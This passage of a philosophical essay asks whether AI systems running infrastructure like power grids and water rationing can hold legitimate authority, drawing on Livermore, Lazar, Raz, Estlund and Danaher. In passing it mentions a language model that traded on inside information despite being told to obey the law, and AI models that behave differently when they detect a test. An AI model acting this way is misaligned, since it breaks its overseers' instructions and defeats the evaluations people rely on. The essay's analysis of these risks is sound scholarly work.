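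The claim about faithful execution also leaves out that someone has to translate the law into code. I-CONnect's *AI, the Rule of Law and Algorithmic Rule by Law* asks who should have the authority to do this, and how to ensure that the code matches the legislature's intention and not that of the executive or its software supplier. Suppose a council tells its utility to "protect vulnerable residents" in a shortage. A programmer must then decide whether that includes a diabetic with insulin in the fridge, a family with a newborn, or everyone over 75. Officials have to interpret vague instructions too, but they can do it case by case, and a resident can argue with them. The programmer decides thousands of cases at once, probably before any of the residents know a decision has been made.

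### Why perfect obedience could be dangerous

Better drafting and testing could reduce these translation errors, but Livermore thinks a deeper problem would remain even if the machine did exactly what an elected government wanted. He argues that liberal democracies depend on friction from officials, who argue with their superiors, demand reasons and drag their feet over orders they oppose, and from judges, who block some orders. Livermore considers this friction a protection against hasty or tyrannical uses of power, although the usual theory of delegation treats it as a defect because an agent is supposed to do what the principal wants.

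Livermore therefore reserves "algocracy" for systems in which "algorithms support public administration within the context of genuinely human institutions". In an "algoarchy", orders take effect without passing through officials who could resist them, which makes the state much more powerful and concentrates that power in a few hands. His use of "algocracy" is milder than the usual one, and much of what other writers fear under that name is closer to his "algoarchy".

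Keeping a human in the loop doesn't prevent algoarchy. Livermore imagines isolated workers in cubicles clicking "approve", which would keep humans in control only formally. An engineer who approves power cuts alone at a screen is in much the same position. If she works with colleagues who discuss the orders, and has a union that would defend her if she refused one, she is part of an institution that can resist.

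Livermore doesn't want friction everywhere, and he thinks Albania's system may be defensible because corruption there is a recognised problem and choosing suppliers looks like a technical task. But he points out that contracts can also help a newer community gain a place in politics, or help local officials build alliances against the governing coalition. A program that stops officials from favouring relatives may also prevent these uses of contracts.

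The main problem with his argument is that friction also protects injustice. After the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated public schools in 1954, officials across the South obstructed the ruling for years. The bankers and recruiters in the European Commission's experiment who ignored a fair AI in favour of their own prejudices were resisting too. A defender of friction could reply that delay usually does less harm than haste, because a government can still carry out a good order later but may be unable to undo a terrible one. That is often true, but delay can also do harm that cannot be undone, as it did to the children who spent their school years in segregated classrooms.

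On a failing grid, even a minute's delay can be disastrous, so checks that slow decisions down are most useful long before an emergency, when people are choosing how to weigh competing priorities. A utility could let its relays act instantly and still require several people to agree, and publish their reasons, before anyone changed which customers the relays disconnect.

Livermore also assumes that an algorithm will always carry out its orders. Current AI doesn't always do so, as the experiment with the language model that traded on inside information showed. Such failures don't provide the protection he has in mind, because citizens can't persuade a machine to fail when they need it to. Developers could deliberately train a grid controller to refuse some orders, such as the president's order to black out a protesting city. That would be a safeguard, but a few people at one company would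 decide which orders to refuse for every utility that bought the controller.

### Lazar's Algorithmic City

Livermore writes about the power that governments exercise through machines, while the philosopher Seth Lazar is more concerned with power over the connections between people. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) uses the name "Algorithmic City" for the network of social relations that algorithms mediate. The intermediaries include search engines, social media, online marketplaces, AI chatbots and software that monitors warehouse workers. The network extends offline, since these systems also shape how people work, trade and meet in the physical world.

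He describes three effects on power. The people who run an intermediary gain power over its users, for example when a change in search rankings ruins a business. Some users gain power over others, for example when a platform's design makes harassment easy. Over time, the intermediary also changes wider social structures, such as how people find work or learn the news. Kingsmith (2026), in *From rule of law to rule of algorithm*, argues that generative AI extends this influence because it constructs the informational environment in which citizens act, whereas earlier systems mostly classified and ranked citizens.

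Law usually shapes people's dealings from outside, while an intermediary determines what form those dealings can take. Lazar compares law to the banks of a river and an intermediary's power to the bonds between the water molecules. Susskind illustrates the contrast with the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's example of a door marked "do not enter" and a locked one. In a system of locked doors, Lazar says, people can refuse only if someone designs that option in.

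Intermediaries such as marriage brokers, languages and markets existed long before computers. A broker adapts to each client but can serve only a few, while languages and markets shape millions of lives but can't be redesigned at will. Algorithmic intermediaries combine a broker's adaptability with a market's reach. Lazar's examples include BlackRock's investment platform Aladdin, which manages $22 trillion of assets.

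Lazar defines governing as settling on, implementing and, if necessary, enforcing the norms that constitute an institution or community. Nobody does this for the price of bread in a competitive market, but the managers of an online marketplace do it when they set, and change at short notice, the rules for which sellers may trade, how they are ranked and what gets them expelled.

Lazar uses a thought experiment to show that such power needs justifying even where nobody gives orders. In "Pre-Emptopolis", people spend most of their time in a virtual world whose designers have removed every forbidden option. Theft and assault are impossible, so there are no police, no punishments and no duty to obey. We could still ask what gave the designers the right to decide what is possible. Theories that treat authority only as a right to command or coerce don't cover that question, and they fit the household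 in a blackout badly for the same reason.

But his account covers only part of infrastructure. He excludes AI that merely informs an official's decision, such as a model that helps a judge decide on bail. A payment network clearly fits, since it determines whether one person's money reaches another. An electricity market probably fits too, because its program sets the terms on which generators and users trade. A relay that disconnects a suburb doesn't mediate a relationship in the same way, although it enforces a norm about who goes without electricity.

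Even a well-run intermediary can lack authority. Facebook set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions about users' posts. Lazar finds the board's rulings often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but says it lacks authority to govern because the company created it unilaterally. An ethics panel that a utility appointed to approve its plans for power cuts would lack authority for the same reason, however wise its members were.

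### Project Cybersyn

Chile tried to build an automatic system for managing public industry that would also give workers more control. Its elected socialist president, Salvador Allende, was rapidly nationalising companies, and by the end of 1971 the state had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 others. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) is a history of Project Cybersyn, the computer network that a Chilean team and the British consultant Stafford Beer designed to help manage these companies. Allende told Beer that the system must work in a "decentralising, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic manner".

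Engineers visited each plant and chose about five figures to monitor, such as output or energy and raw material use. They also included the share of employees absent, as a measure of "social unease". Each company sent its figures daily by telex, a network of machines for sending typed messages. In Santiago, a program on a single mainframe discarded any figures within the normal range.

An unusual figure set off a warning. Under Beer's design, the warning would at first go only to the company's government-appointed manager, who would have a fixed time to solve the problem. If he failed, it would go to a committee for his industry, then to the state development corporation. If a textile mill's output fell on a Monday and the manager had five days, he could repair the looms before officials in Santiago heard about the problem. If he had no time, they would hear about it that night. Beer called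 the choice of this period "designing freedom", and much of the balance between local and central control did depend on it.

The program never gave an order, so in the terms used earlier it only advised. Beer's design gave company managers protected time before the development corporation saw the results. But the engineer who led the Chilean programming team told Medina that his office sent the results to the corporation without notifying the managers, so the corporation saw them first.

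The system's most important test came in October 1972, when 40,000 truck owners stopped work, some of them blocking roads, to try to shut down the country. Allende's supporters called it an "employers' lockout" and his opponents "the national strike", according to *Chile: the balanced view*, a collection of articles on the period. The government set up command centres for food, fuel, transport and other essentials, and linked them with the telex machines. The network carried about 2,000 messages a day and helped the government last until the strike ended on 2 November, according to Medina's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2012). One official credited the network with coordinating the 200 trucks that remained loyal.

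Cybersyn's most important part in the crisis was a way for people to send each other messages. They reported which roads were open and where fuel was running short, and other people decided what to do. Two months later, a British newspaper ran the headline "Chile Run by Computer", which was almost the opposite of what had happened.

The truck owners could nearly halt the country because goods didn't move without drivers. With a large driverless fleet, the government could have kept the shops supplied and ignored the strike. Allende's supporters might have welcomed that, since the strikers had American funding and wanted to bring down an elected government. But the same fleet would have been just as useful to the generals who overthrew Allende the following year.

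Cybersyn did much less for workers' participation. Medina recounts in *Project Cybersyn* that Beer wanted workers to design the models of their factories because they knew the work best. In practice, engineers often talked down to them or dealt only with management, and most workers never knew the system existed. One member of the team wrote to Beer that people accepted his work as long as it helped with "more effective traditional management". The control room had large buttons instead of keyboards, partly so that workers' committees could use it one day, but it never came into regular use.

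Part of the reason was lack of time. By May 1973 the network included, to some degree, 26.7% of the nationalised companies, and these companies earned half of the sector's revenue. The coup in September ended the project before its training programmes for workers could have much effect. Medina (2015), in *Rethinking algorithmic regulation*, acknowledges that nobody knows how the system would have worked in the long term. Still, officials got their daily reports within about a year, while workers were still waiting for their part of the system. The reports helped people who already had power and wanted the information, whereas worker participation would have required managers and engineers to give up some of their power.

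Cybersyn gives little support to the idea that machines rule, because an elected president set its aims and people remained free to ignore its warnings. It only partly supports the idea of democracy with better tools, since the government gained better information but most citizens gained no new way to take part. Beer feared that his tools "could become instruments of oppression" if people used them without the rest of his plan. The repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa both invited him to build something similar.

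### Do the owners rule instead?

In Chile it was easy to see that people were in charge. Many critics of the phrase "rule by machines" think people are always in charge, and that the phrase hides the real rulers. Susskind writes that every digital system has a human designer, owner or controller behind it who decides its moral direction, or fails to. Farrell and Fourcade say these people disappear behind an "algorithmic curtain". Lazar mostly agrees. When he writes that an intermediary exercises power, he usually means that it enables its designers or operators to do so.

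This objection seems right about most of the systems now running infrastructure, because engineers and planners chose their settings. Naming these people matters because a minister who can blame the algorithm may never have to defend the policy. But people in C have little reason to feel relieved if a software company rules them instead of its software. The objection changes the conclusion of the four-premise argument but doesn't make it less worrying.

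It also assumes that the owners control what their systems do. Lazar thinks an AI system itself exercises power when its decisions materially affect people in ways that its designers and operators could neither foresee nor control. He cites chatbots that developers train to follow a set of written principles. In the first version written for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, the principles overlapped and conflicted with no order of priority, so the model had to do much of the interpreting. Lazar adds that exercising power in this sense doesn't make the machine morally responsible.

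Suppose a minister tells a utility to protect vulnerable households. A software company trains a controller on records of past power cuts and the complaints that followed, and the utility switches it on. The controller learns to spare districts where people complain quickly, which are mostly well off. Nobody chose that rule. The minister can point to her instruction, the company to the data and the utility to the contract, and all three may be telling the truth. If people can still correct the controller once somebody notices, they have power over it, even if they have used that power carelessly. But if the override is no longer usable, the owner's control is mostly nominal.

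In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that companies depend on economic and legal power to develop AI, but that the technology increasingly exceeds what even the strictest legal and political systems can control. That claim is too sweeping for most public services today. The English government dropped its exam algorithm within days, and a court can still order a utility to stop using a program. The claim becomes more plausible as other services come to depend on the program, because a judge might then hesitate to give the order.

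### Three tests

Whether a system is a tool or something closer to a ruler depends on who sets its aims, who can change them in practice, and whether anyone can still refuse its decisions.

| System | Who sets the aims | Who can change them in practice | Who can still refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado River cuts | State and federal governments | The same governments, by negotiating again | A state can hold out for better terms |
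| Dispatch program with outage costs in a settings file | Planners | Planners, or a regulator who knows about the figures | Operators, if they have time |
| Cybersyn in 1972 | An elected government | Officials and engineers | Managers, workers and truck owners |
| Online marketplace | Its owner | Its owner | Sellers, if they can afford to lose their customers there |
| Learning controller that three other services depend on | The utility, and partly its training data | Nobody, at short notice | Nobody |

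A system can do well on one test and badly on another. In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict", computers manage the world economy so benevolently that the politicians still in office can't tell whether their aims and decisions are really their own. Staunæs discusses the story as a warning in *Democracy as a Governance Algorithm* and proposes that the people subject to such a system must be able to halt, inspect and change it.

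Staunæs turns this into a ranking. Any acceptable system must first keep the infrastructure people depend on above a minimum standard. Systems that meet this standard are then ranked as more democratic the more easily people can contest and change them, regardless of how well they perform. This rightly prevents a utility from using lower bills to make up for being less accountable. But taken literally, the ranking would also place a water system that is very slightly easier to challenge above one that leaks half as much.

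Refusal is the hardest test to apply, because nobody could ration electricity if every household had a veto. The truck owners' refusal also nearly brought down Chile's elected government. But it should remain possible for an order to fail if enough of the people needed to carry it out think it is wrong. Automation can reduce the number of people needed to one. Yet a controller that did badly on all three tests might still leave fewer homes without power than any human crew would.

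## Can good results give a machine the right to rule?

People who depend on a controller can still ask why they should obey it, however well it works. The best-known theory that lets good results justify authority is the "service conception", developed by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz had laws and governments in mind, but his theory doesn't generally require rulers to win elections or obtain consent, so a machine that does its job well enough might qualify as a legitimate authority.

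### Raz's service conception

Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer is that an authority must serve the people it commands, by helping them do what they already have reason to do. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, finds three conditions that the theory clearly imposes:

- People must act more in line with the reasons that already apply to them if they follow the authority's orders than if they rely on their own judgement. Raz calls this the normal justification thesis.
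- Acting well on the matter must be more important than deciding for oneself (the independence condition).
- The authority must base its orders on its own attempt to weigh those people's reasons (the dependence thesis).

*Authority and Expertise* (Viehoff 2016) gives the example of someone who has a heart attack on a plane. A doctor on board can't resuscitate the patient himself, but he can tell another passenger how to do it. She already has a duty to try to save the patient, and the best way to do that is to follow the doctor's orders. She should therefore do what he tells her because he tells her to.

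The doctor's orders replace her own opinion about what to do next. Suppose he would be right about nine steps in ten and she about six. If she followed her own opinion whenever they disagreed, she would get only six right. But he has this authority only over the resuscitation, and a heart surgeon in the next row, who knows more than he does, may have no reason to obey him.

The passenger doesn't need to understand why the orders work, which makes the theory promising for machines. The dependence thesis is harder for a machine to satisfy. The pumping programs described earlier fall short because they are designed mainly to cut the electricity bill. A controller whose objective function includes the needs of the people it serves comes closer. But if only its designers have really weighed those needs, any authority would seem to belong to the designers.

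### Rationing water in a drought

A hypothetical town of 10,000 households has 600 million litres in its reservoir and expects no rain for 200 days. It can use 3 million litres a day, or 300 litres per household, without running out. Everyone wants to take only a fair share, but people can't easily work out what that is, and the average household uses 360 litres. The reservoir runs dry after 167 days, about a month before rain is expected. The water would last if everyone instead obeyed an AI controller that measured the reservoir and limited each household to 300 litres a day.

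This seems to satisfy the normal justification thesis. People already had a strong reason not to leave their neighbours without water, and they act on that reason better by obeying the machine than by guessing.

However, a single household that ignores the limit makes almost no difference. If it uses 360 litres a day while everyone else obeys, the town runs out about six minutes early. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem for governments, which can usually do their work whether or not any one person obeys. The philosopher Christopher Wellman argues that fairness requires people who benefit from others' restraint in a vital shared effort to contribute their own share. That gives the household a good reason to obey, but the reason comes from what its neighbours are doing, so it would be just as strong if the town clerk had worked out the same limit by hand.

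The independence condition restricts what else the controller may order. The controller might calculate that a family would be happier if it skipped baths and watered its beans. Even if that were right, the choice should be the family's, because how it uses its 300 litres is part of how it chooses to live. Some cases are less clear. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* points out that people may have no way to weigh better results against the value of deciding for themselves. A family that uses 40 litres a day for ritual washing might struggle to say how severe a drought would have to be before someone else should decide.

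Raz's condition concerns individuals, but a town may also have choices it should make for itself. The political philosopher Anna Stilz argues that people have an interest in living under institutions that reflect their judgements and priorities. Suppose the town's commercial vegetable growers will lose their crops unless every household gives up another 50 litres of water a day. The decision affects who stays in business and what the town will be like in ten years. Even if a machine could make that decision better, the residents would lose something by not making it themselves.

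Raz's theory also explains only why people should obey, whereas Cape Town's water meters, like a blackout, worked without anyone's obedience. Such cases call for a justification of the liberty to enforce a limit. According to functionalist theories, a state has this liberty when its rule is necessary for some morally urgent end, and keeping people supplied with drinking water surely counts. But the controller's rule isn't necessary if the town clerk's limit would also make the water last until the rain, even if the controller would waste less.

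The philosopher A. John Simmons objects to functionalism with the case of a state that annexes part of another and then governs it well. Most people think it still has no right to rule there. Functionalists can reply that people react this way because real annexations tend to bring violence and injustice. That reply is less convincing for a water system. If a neighbouring city's AI took over the town's valves one night, hurt nobody and reduced leaks by a third, residents could still reasonably ask what gave the city the right to control them.

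### The case for rule by the knowledgeable

The philosopher Jason Brennan defends a milder epistocracy than Plato's, and bases his case on the harm that incompetent rulers do. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (Brennan 2011) starts with three juries. One pays no attention to the trial, another relies on conspiracy theories, and the third convicts a defendant because he is a Muslim. Brennan argues that defendants have no duty to accept such verdicts and that enforcing them would be unjust.

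From this he derives a "competence principle". When a decision can take away people's life, liberty or property, or greatly alter their prospects, it is unjust to force it on them unless competent and morally reasonable people made it in a competent and morally reasonable way. He applies the principle to police officers, judges, central bankers and voters, who choose the people with power over everyone else. He would therefore let only sufficiently competent citizens vote.

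In the drought, the competence principle counts against a town council that sets the ration without reading the reservoir figures, but it doesn't clearly favour the machine. Brennan applies the principle to each decision separately, so a jury's good record in other trials can't justify an irrational verdict. Likewise, a controller's sensible treatment of almost every household wouldn't justify cutting off a dialysis patient's water because of a faulty sensor.

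The principle also requires people to be competent enough, not to be the best available. A good surgeon doesn't become incompetent when the hospital buys a robot that operates better. Brennan drew a related distinction in a comment on Econlib (2011), between a principle that gives experts power and one that denies power to the incompetent. His argument needs only the second principle, which could show that a careless council shouldn't ration water but not that a machine should.

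### Would the objections apply to a faultless ruler?

*Estlund on Epistocracy* divides the usual argument for epistocracy into three claims: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know them should rule. Some objections deny that such an elite exists, and these may fail if a machine really does know best. But an objection to the third claim could apply even to a ruler that never made a mistake.

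The political scientist Robert Dahl mostly doubted that any elite was fit to rule. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he argued that guardians would need to understand what is good for people, reliably want to bring it about, and have the technical knowledge to do so. According to Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Dahl held that these requirements are practically impossible to meet and that no identifiable group has ever met them. Rost notes that a superintelligent machine might appear to meet the knowledge requirements.

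A machine could also lack some of the motives that corrupt human guardians. But that doesn't guarantee it will act for people's good. The model that traded on inside information did so even though it had been told to obey the law. If developers solved that problem, much of Dahl's case would no longer hold, but his view that people learn to act responsibly by governing themselves would still apply. A faultless controller would always keep the town supplied with water, but residents would get no practice in working out how to share it.

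The political theorist Hélène Landemore bases her objection even more on the limits of experts. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that a large, diverse group can make better decisions than a few of the ablest people, because able people with similar training tend to miss the same things. Suppose a drought plan has ten hidden faults. Three hydrologists all find the same six. A nurse, a launderette owner and a top-floor tenant find only three each, but theirs are all different, so together they find nine.

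A machine that found all ten would make the group unnecessary, but one that found eight would still benefit from residents who could spot the other two, such as a street where several people need home dialysis. Landemore's argument is therefore a good reason to consult people as long as machines miss things people know. Rost adds that the argument assumes group members think in broadly similar ways, and that nobody has shown whether it holds against a very different kind of mind.

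Landemore draws on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which also assumes that everyone in the group agrees on what counts as a better solution. Diversity can help a town find a plan that loses less water, but the result doesn't cover a dispute between gardeners and households over who should get less.

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what governments should do, but he denies that this gives them authority. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls the move from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy" and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He points out that doctors may treat us mainly because we consent. Their expertise is a reason to consent, but most people have never consented to their government.

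Estlund asks us to suppose that the Pope really knows God's will. Atheists would then be mistaken, but it wouldn't follow that a government may force them to live by Catholic doctrine. He thinks political power needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including some that are wrong. A claim to know best usually fails this test, even if it is true. Brennan concedes that epistocracy seems to fail this test too, and argues only that epistocracy is less unjust than giving everyone a vote.

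In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan says that "because I know best" sounds like a more satisfactory reason for ruling than democracy's answer, "because there are more of us". Part of Estlund's answer, quoted by Landa and Pevnick (2019), is that epistocracy formally and permanently subjects some people to the rule of others, while majority rule does not. Landa and Pevnick doubt that this defence of direct democracy extends to representative democracy, where elected politicians rule over voters. Still, voters can replace politicians and run for office themselves. If the town made the controller its permanent ruler, no resident could ever hold that position.

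Results still matter in Estlund's own theory. A jury's verdict binds people even when it is wrong, but only because trials do better than chance at telling the guilty from the innocent. He thinks democratic laws have authority for a similar reason. Choosing laws by lottery would give everyone an equal chance, but nobody would think the results deserved the same respect. On this view, a procedure must be reasonably good at finding the right answer, but it doesn't need to be the best. A council that rationed water reasonably well could therefore have authority even if a more accurate machine had none.

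David Rondel (2012) makes a related criticism of Raz in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, arguing that the quality of decisions can't fully explain why democratic ones have authority. If the council voted for a limit of 300 litres and the controller calculated the same figure, a theory based only on results couldn't easily explain why the vote might add anything.

Lazar's criticism of Facebook's Oversight Board rested on a similar idea, and *Automatic Authorities* (2024) applies it to public health. During the pandemic, Apple and Google limited what data contact-tracing apps on their phones could collect, and Britain abandoned an app that didn't fit their design. The companies had good privacy reasons. But someone could think they struck the right balance between privacy and public health and still believe that elected governments should have made the decision.

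### What a track record can show

Good results are evidence of authority only if people can agree which results are good. Viehoff compares judging a ruler with judging a shoemaker. A customer who can't make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits, and two people who disagree about medicine can both see that one doctor's patients recover more often. But a person can check whether someone else has made a good moral decision only by using the same moral judgement she would have used to make it herself.

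Suppose the town compares its controller with the water committee that managed the last drought. The invented figures below show what share of their usual water households lost and what share of their crop gardeners lost, so lower is better.

| Who rationed the water | Households' loss | Gardeners' loss | Score if household losses count four times as much | Score if they count twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
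| Committee | 20% | 30% | 110 | 70 |
| Controller | 10% | 60% | 100 | 80 |

The controller wins with a weight of four but loses with a weight of two. If its designers built it to use a weight of four, it should do well when evaluators use the same weight. That result is evidence that it carries out its task competently, but it can't show that four was the right weight. The choice of weight needs a separate justification, as did the outage costs in the blackout example.

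Sometimes the weights don't matter because one ruler gets better results for everyone. If the controller could reduce the households' loss to 10% and the gardeners' to 20%, both groups would have good reason to prefer it to the committee. But it might also have a plan in which households lose 16% and gardeners only 8%. Both plans beat the committee's, but the households would want the first and the gardeners the second, so outperforming the committee doesn't determine which plan to choose.

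Viehoff allows one way people could test a ruler's moral judgement. If someone's quick decisions usually match what we conclude after long reflection, we have reason to follow that person in an emergency, when we have to act before we have had time to think.

The town could try this by giving a panel of residents several months to consider 40 urgent decisions from past droughts. Suppose their conclusions match the controller's choices in 36 cases and the committee's in 28. A panel of gardeners reviews the same cases and agrees with the controller in 22 and the committee in 30. The residents then have a reason to follow the controller, while the gardeners have a reason to follow the committee. Viehoff thinks this would usually happen in a society with deep moral disagreements. Each person may be able to identify someone with better judgement, but they won't all identify the same one, and political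 authority has to cover nearly everyone.

People could instead obey a controller because it has an official certificate, much as young children obey their parents without knowing why parents are usually better judges. The certificate would make it easy to agree on which controller to obey. But companies would have an incentive to pass the certification test without building a better controller, and residents who relied on the certificate might not notice when it stopped being a reliable sign of a good one. Viehoff doubts that anyone in politics would have both the power and the motive to correct this. For a utility, a regulator could correct it by withdrawing the certificate, but would still need to decide what the test should measure.

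Rost also warns that a far more capable machine might be the only one able to tell whether a measure captured what people cared about. But the town has a problem even with figures everyone can read. Its residents know exactly how much water and how many crops they lost, and still disagree about which loss was worse.

### How far results reach

Good results can justify orders once the aim is settled. Viehoff gives the example of citizens who have a democratically imposed duty to limit the spread of a disease. If obeying the government's chief scientist is the best way to do that, the scientist may have authority over how they do it. Viehoff doesn't regard this as typical political authority, because governments usually also claim the right to decide how much competing aims matter.

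Orders during the drought could fall on either side of this line:

| Order | What a good record would need to show | Can results alone justify obeying it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Boil your tap water today" | Laboratory tests confirmed earlier warnings | Yes |
| "Close these valves to isolate a burst main" | Crews who followed earlier orders lost less water | Yes |
| "Use no more than 3 million litres a day in total" | Reservoir forecasts were accurate | Only after someone decides how much risk to take |
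| "Every household must give up 50 litres for the gardeners" | The right people bore the losses | No |
| "Skip your bath and water the beans" | Families were happier | No, families should decide |

Setting the limit on total use takes a judgment about risk as well as a calculation, because the rain might come late. A limit of 300 litres per household makes the water last 200 days, while 270 litres makes it last 222. The stricter limit is safer but makes daily life harder, so choosing between them means deciding how much hardship a smaller risk is worth. The council could require the chance of running out to stay below one in twenty and let the controller work out the limit. A good forecasting record would then be a strong reason to accept the controller's limit.

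A good record can also be a reason to give a machine an official job. Viehoff distinguishes the claim that people should obey experts because of their expertise from the claim that experts should fill posts whose authority comes from elsewhere. Suppose an elected council creates the post of water controller, and residents have a duty to respect the council's decisions. The council should then choose a reliable candidate, which might be a machine. But if it mistakenly chose the worse of two systems, residents would have to follow that system, and the better one would have no authority over them.

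In an emergency, a machine might have to set priorities that nobody has settled. If a pipe bursts at midnight and there is only enough pressure for the hospital or the eastern suburbs, someone or something must choose before the council can meet. A controller with a good record may be the best guide available, as a doctor may be when a passenger falls ill on a plane. It could be right to follow the controller that night, but its success wouldn't entitle it to decide who goes without water the following week.

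## Must the governed be able to understand the reasons?

The morning after the pipe burst, people in the eastern suburbs may accept that somebody had to go without water and still want to know why it was them. Suppose the utility can tell them only that the controller made the decision and that its decisions are usually good. Many political philosophers would say this isn't enough, because rulers owe people reasons they can follow. If those philosophers are right, a controller that nobody understands may lack legitimacy even when it makes the best possible choice.

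### Opaque although nothing is hidden

In *The threat of algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher models an argument about algorithms on Estlund's objection to rule by experts:

1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and comprehend it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves people less room to do either.
3. Therefore, growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

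Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both outcomes and procedures, so a court must usually reach the right verdict and also treat witnesses decently, and success at one doesn't excuse failure at the other. On this view, an opaque controller's excellent record counts in its favour, but its opacity still counts against it.

Danaher uses "opacity" to mean that human reason can't follow the basis for a decision. He distinguishes this from the covert collection and use of people's data, which he calls "hiddenness". A system can be opaque even if its owner hides nothing. Suppose the utility published all 2 million numbers that make up its controller. A resident who read one number every second, day and night, would finish in about 23 days and still not know why her street had lost its water.

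Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so unrelated products sit side by side. Everyone can understand that this saves space, but no worker could find anything without the software's directions.

Danaher argues that citizens need to understand a public system in more detail than these workers understand the warehouse. If a tax authority uses a program to choose whom to audit, people must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though they needn't understand everything about it. Knowing only that it looks for likely tax evaders isn't enough. He sees three obstacles: companies and governments keep their programs secret, learning programs develop their own rules, and each new program works on top of many others, so understanding one of them may explain little.

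Danaher requires both participation and comprehension, but either can exist without the other. Residents can fully understand a lottery that decides whose water is shut off, yet have no influence on the result. They could also vote to install a controller that none of them understands. Which case is worse depends on why understanding matters.

### Acceptable reasons and open discussion

The philosophers John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas set different tests for legitimate power. As Rost explains, Rawls's test concerns the content of a justification and Habermas's concerns the process that produces the law.

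Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Those who use this power must be able to justify it with public reasons, ones that all reasonable citizens could accept. Rawls applied this requirement to constitutional essentials and basic justice, so it wouldn't cover every pump setting at a waterworks, but it plausibly covers who gets drinking water in an emergency. Habermas held that legitimate law must come from discussion among free and equal citizens.

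A machine could pass Rawls's test and fail Habermas's. Suppose the controller announces that the hospital and homes with dialysis machines will keep their water, and that everyone else will lose it for two hours, one street at a time. Every reasonable resident could accept that justification. But the residents never discussed the rule, and the controller can't join their discussion as a fellow citizen who will have to live with the result.

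The reverse is also possible, at least in part. Residents could meet, hear each other out and agree to follow whatever ranking of streets the controller produces. They would have chosen the controller through free discussion, but if nobody could understand the ranking, nobody could say whether its reasons were acceptable. Habermas could add that the residents discussed only who should decide, never the ranking itself. The more the agreement leaves to the controller, the less their discussion justifies any particular cut.

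Rost argues that a superintelligent ruler would fail both tests, because people couldn't follow its reasoning and it wouldn't take part in human discussion. The claim about Rawls needs a qualification, because people can sometimes check a plan without knowing how a machine found it. A program might search millions of combinations of valves in a way no engineer could retrace, but anyone with a map and a list could check that the hospital has water and that no street loses it for more than two hours. People could then understand the justification for the plan even though they couldn't follow the search. Rost's argument is stronger when the justification itself is too complicated, for example when a plan is best only because of a forecast that nobody can assess.

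People can also understand a reason and still have good grounds to reject it. The controller described earlier learned to spare districts where people complain quickly, which is a simple rule but an unfair one. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Reuben Binns proposes using public reason to judge the accounts organisations give of their algorithms. On his approach, citizens needn't abide by an algorithm if they could reasonably reject either its standards of evidence or its values. They could reasonably reject both in the complaint rule, since complaints are poor evidence of need and confident complainers don't deserve more water.

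How serious opacity is also depends on its cause. A companion paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), compares systems whose secrets a court could order disclosed with systems for which disclosure wouldn't be enough. The table adds some causes from other sources.

| Why people can't follow the decision | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The owner keeps the method secret | COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending | Disclosure |
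| Nobody kept the records | A utility that can't reconstruct what its AI did | Saving the inputs and the version of the model |
| Nobody can interpret the model yet | A large neural network | Better tools, or a simpler model |
| The system behaves differently when it detects a test | Some recent AI models | Evidence from normal use, though this may also mislead |
| No human mind could follow the reasoning | A hypothetical superintelligent ruler | No known remedy, except not using it |

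COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, shows that a system can be opaque without being especially accurate. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider its scores when sentencing, but required warnings about its limits and said the scores couldn't determine a sentence. Researchers later found that COMPAS predicted reoffending about as well as untrained volunteers did, so the public got very little in return for going without an explanation.

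### Why Danaher doubts the remedies

One response to the threat is resistance. The writer Evgeny Morozov urges people to sabotage such systems and make them a political issue. Danaher doubts that this would work, because the technology is everywhere and so familiar that people stop noticing it. More importantly, he doubts that resistance would be right, because algorithms help power grids use renewable energy and help understaffed tax offices find evaders.

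Automated systems might also be fairer than officials. Danaher cites the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who argues that automated profiling can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. Zarsky suspects that some people in the majority dislike automation because they would lose the benefit of that bias. Danaher replies that programmers can build the same prejudices into their code, but he thinks careful design could reduce them. Someone who sabotaged a fair system to make decisions easier to understand might bring back an unfair one.

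Danaher also considers ways to keep the algorithms and help people understand them, which he calls accommodation.

| Proposal | Danaher's objection |
|---|---|
| People review the algorithm's decisions | Nobody can properly review a system that nobody can interpret, and if only specialists can interpret it, everyone else depends on them |
| Drugs or implants improve people's thinking | Even the ablest people couldn't follow patterns in billions of pieces of data |
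| Citizens use cameras and other devices to monitor the authorities | This gives them more data but not more understanding |
| Everyone has a personal AI assistant | Someone else has to build it, and people may simply defer to it |

He calls merging human minds with computers "highly fanciful and speculative". He thinks the most promising option is to combine a legal right of review with some enhancement of human abilities, but he doubts that the technology will arrive in time.

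Personal assistants have changed the most since 2016. A resident can now give a chatbot a 300-page drought plan and ask what it means for her street. Danaher's evidence against such partnerships between people and machines came from chess, where top players could be poor partners for a computer because they second-guessed it. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little, which supports his point that people may get better results by deferring to a machine, without understanding more themselves. But a player can use a program to learn why a move is bad by playing it and seeing how it loses. An assistant could help a resident test a drought plan in the same way, provided it represents the plan accurately.

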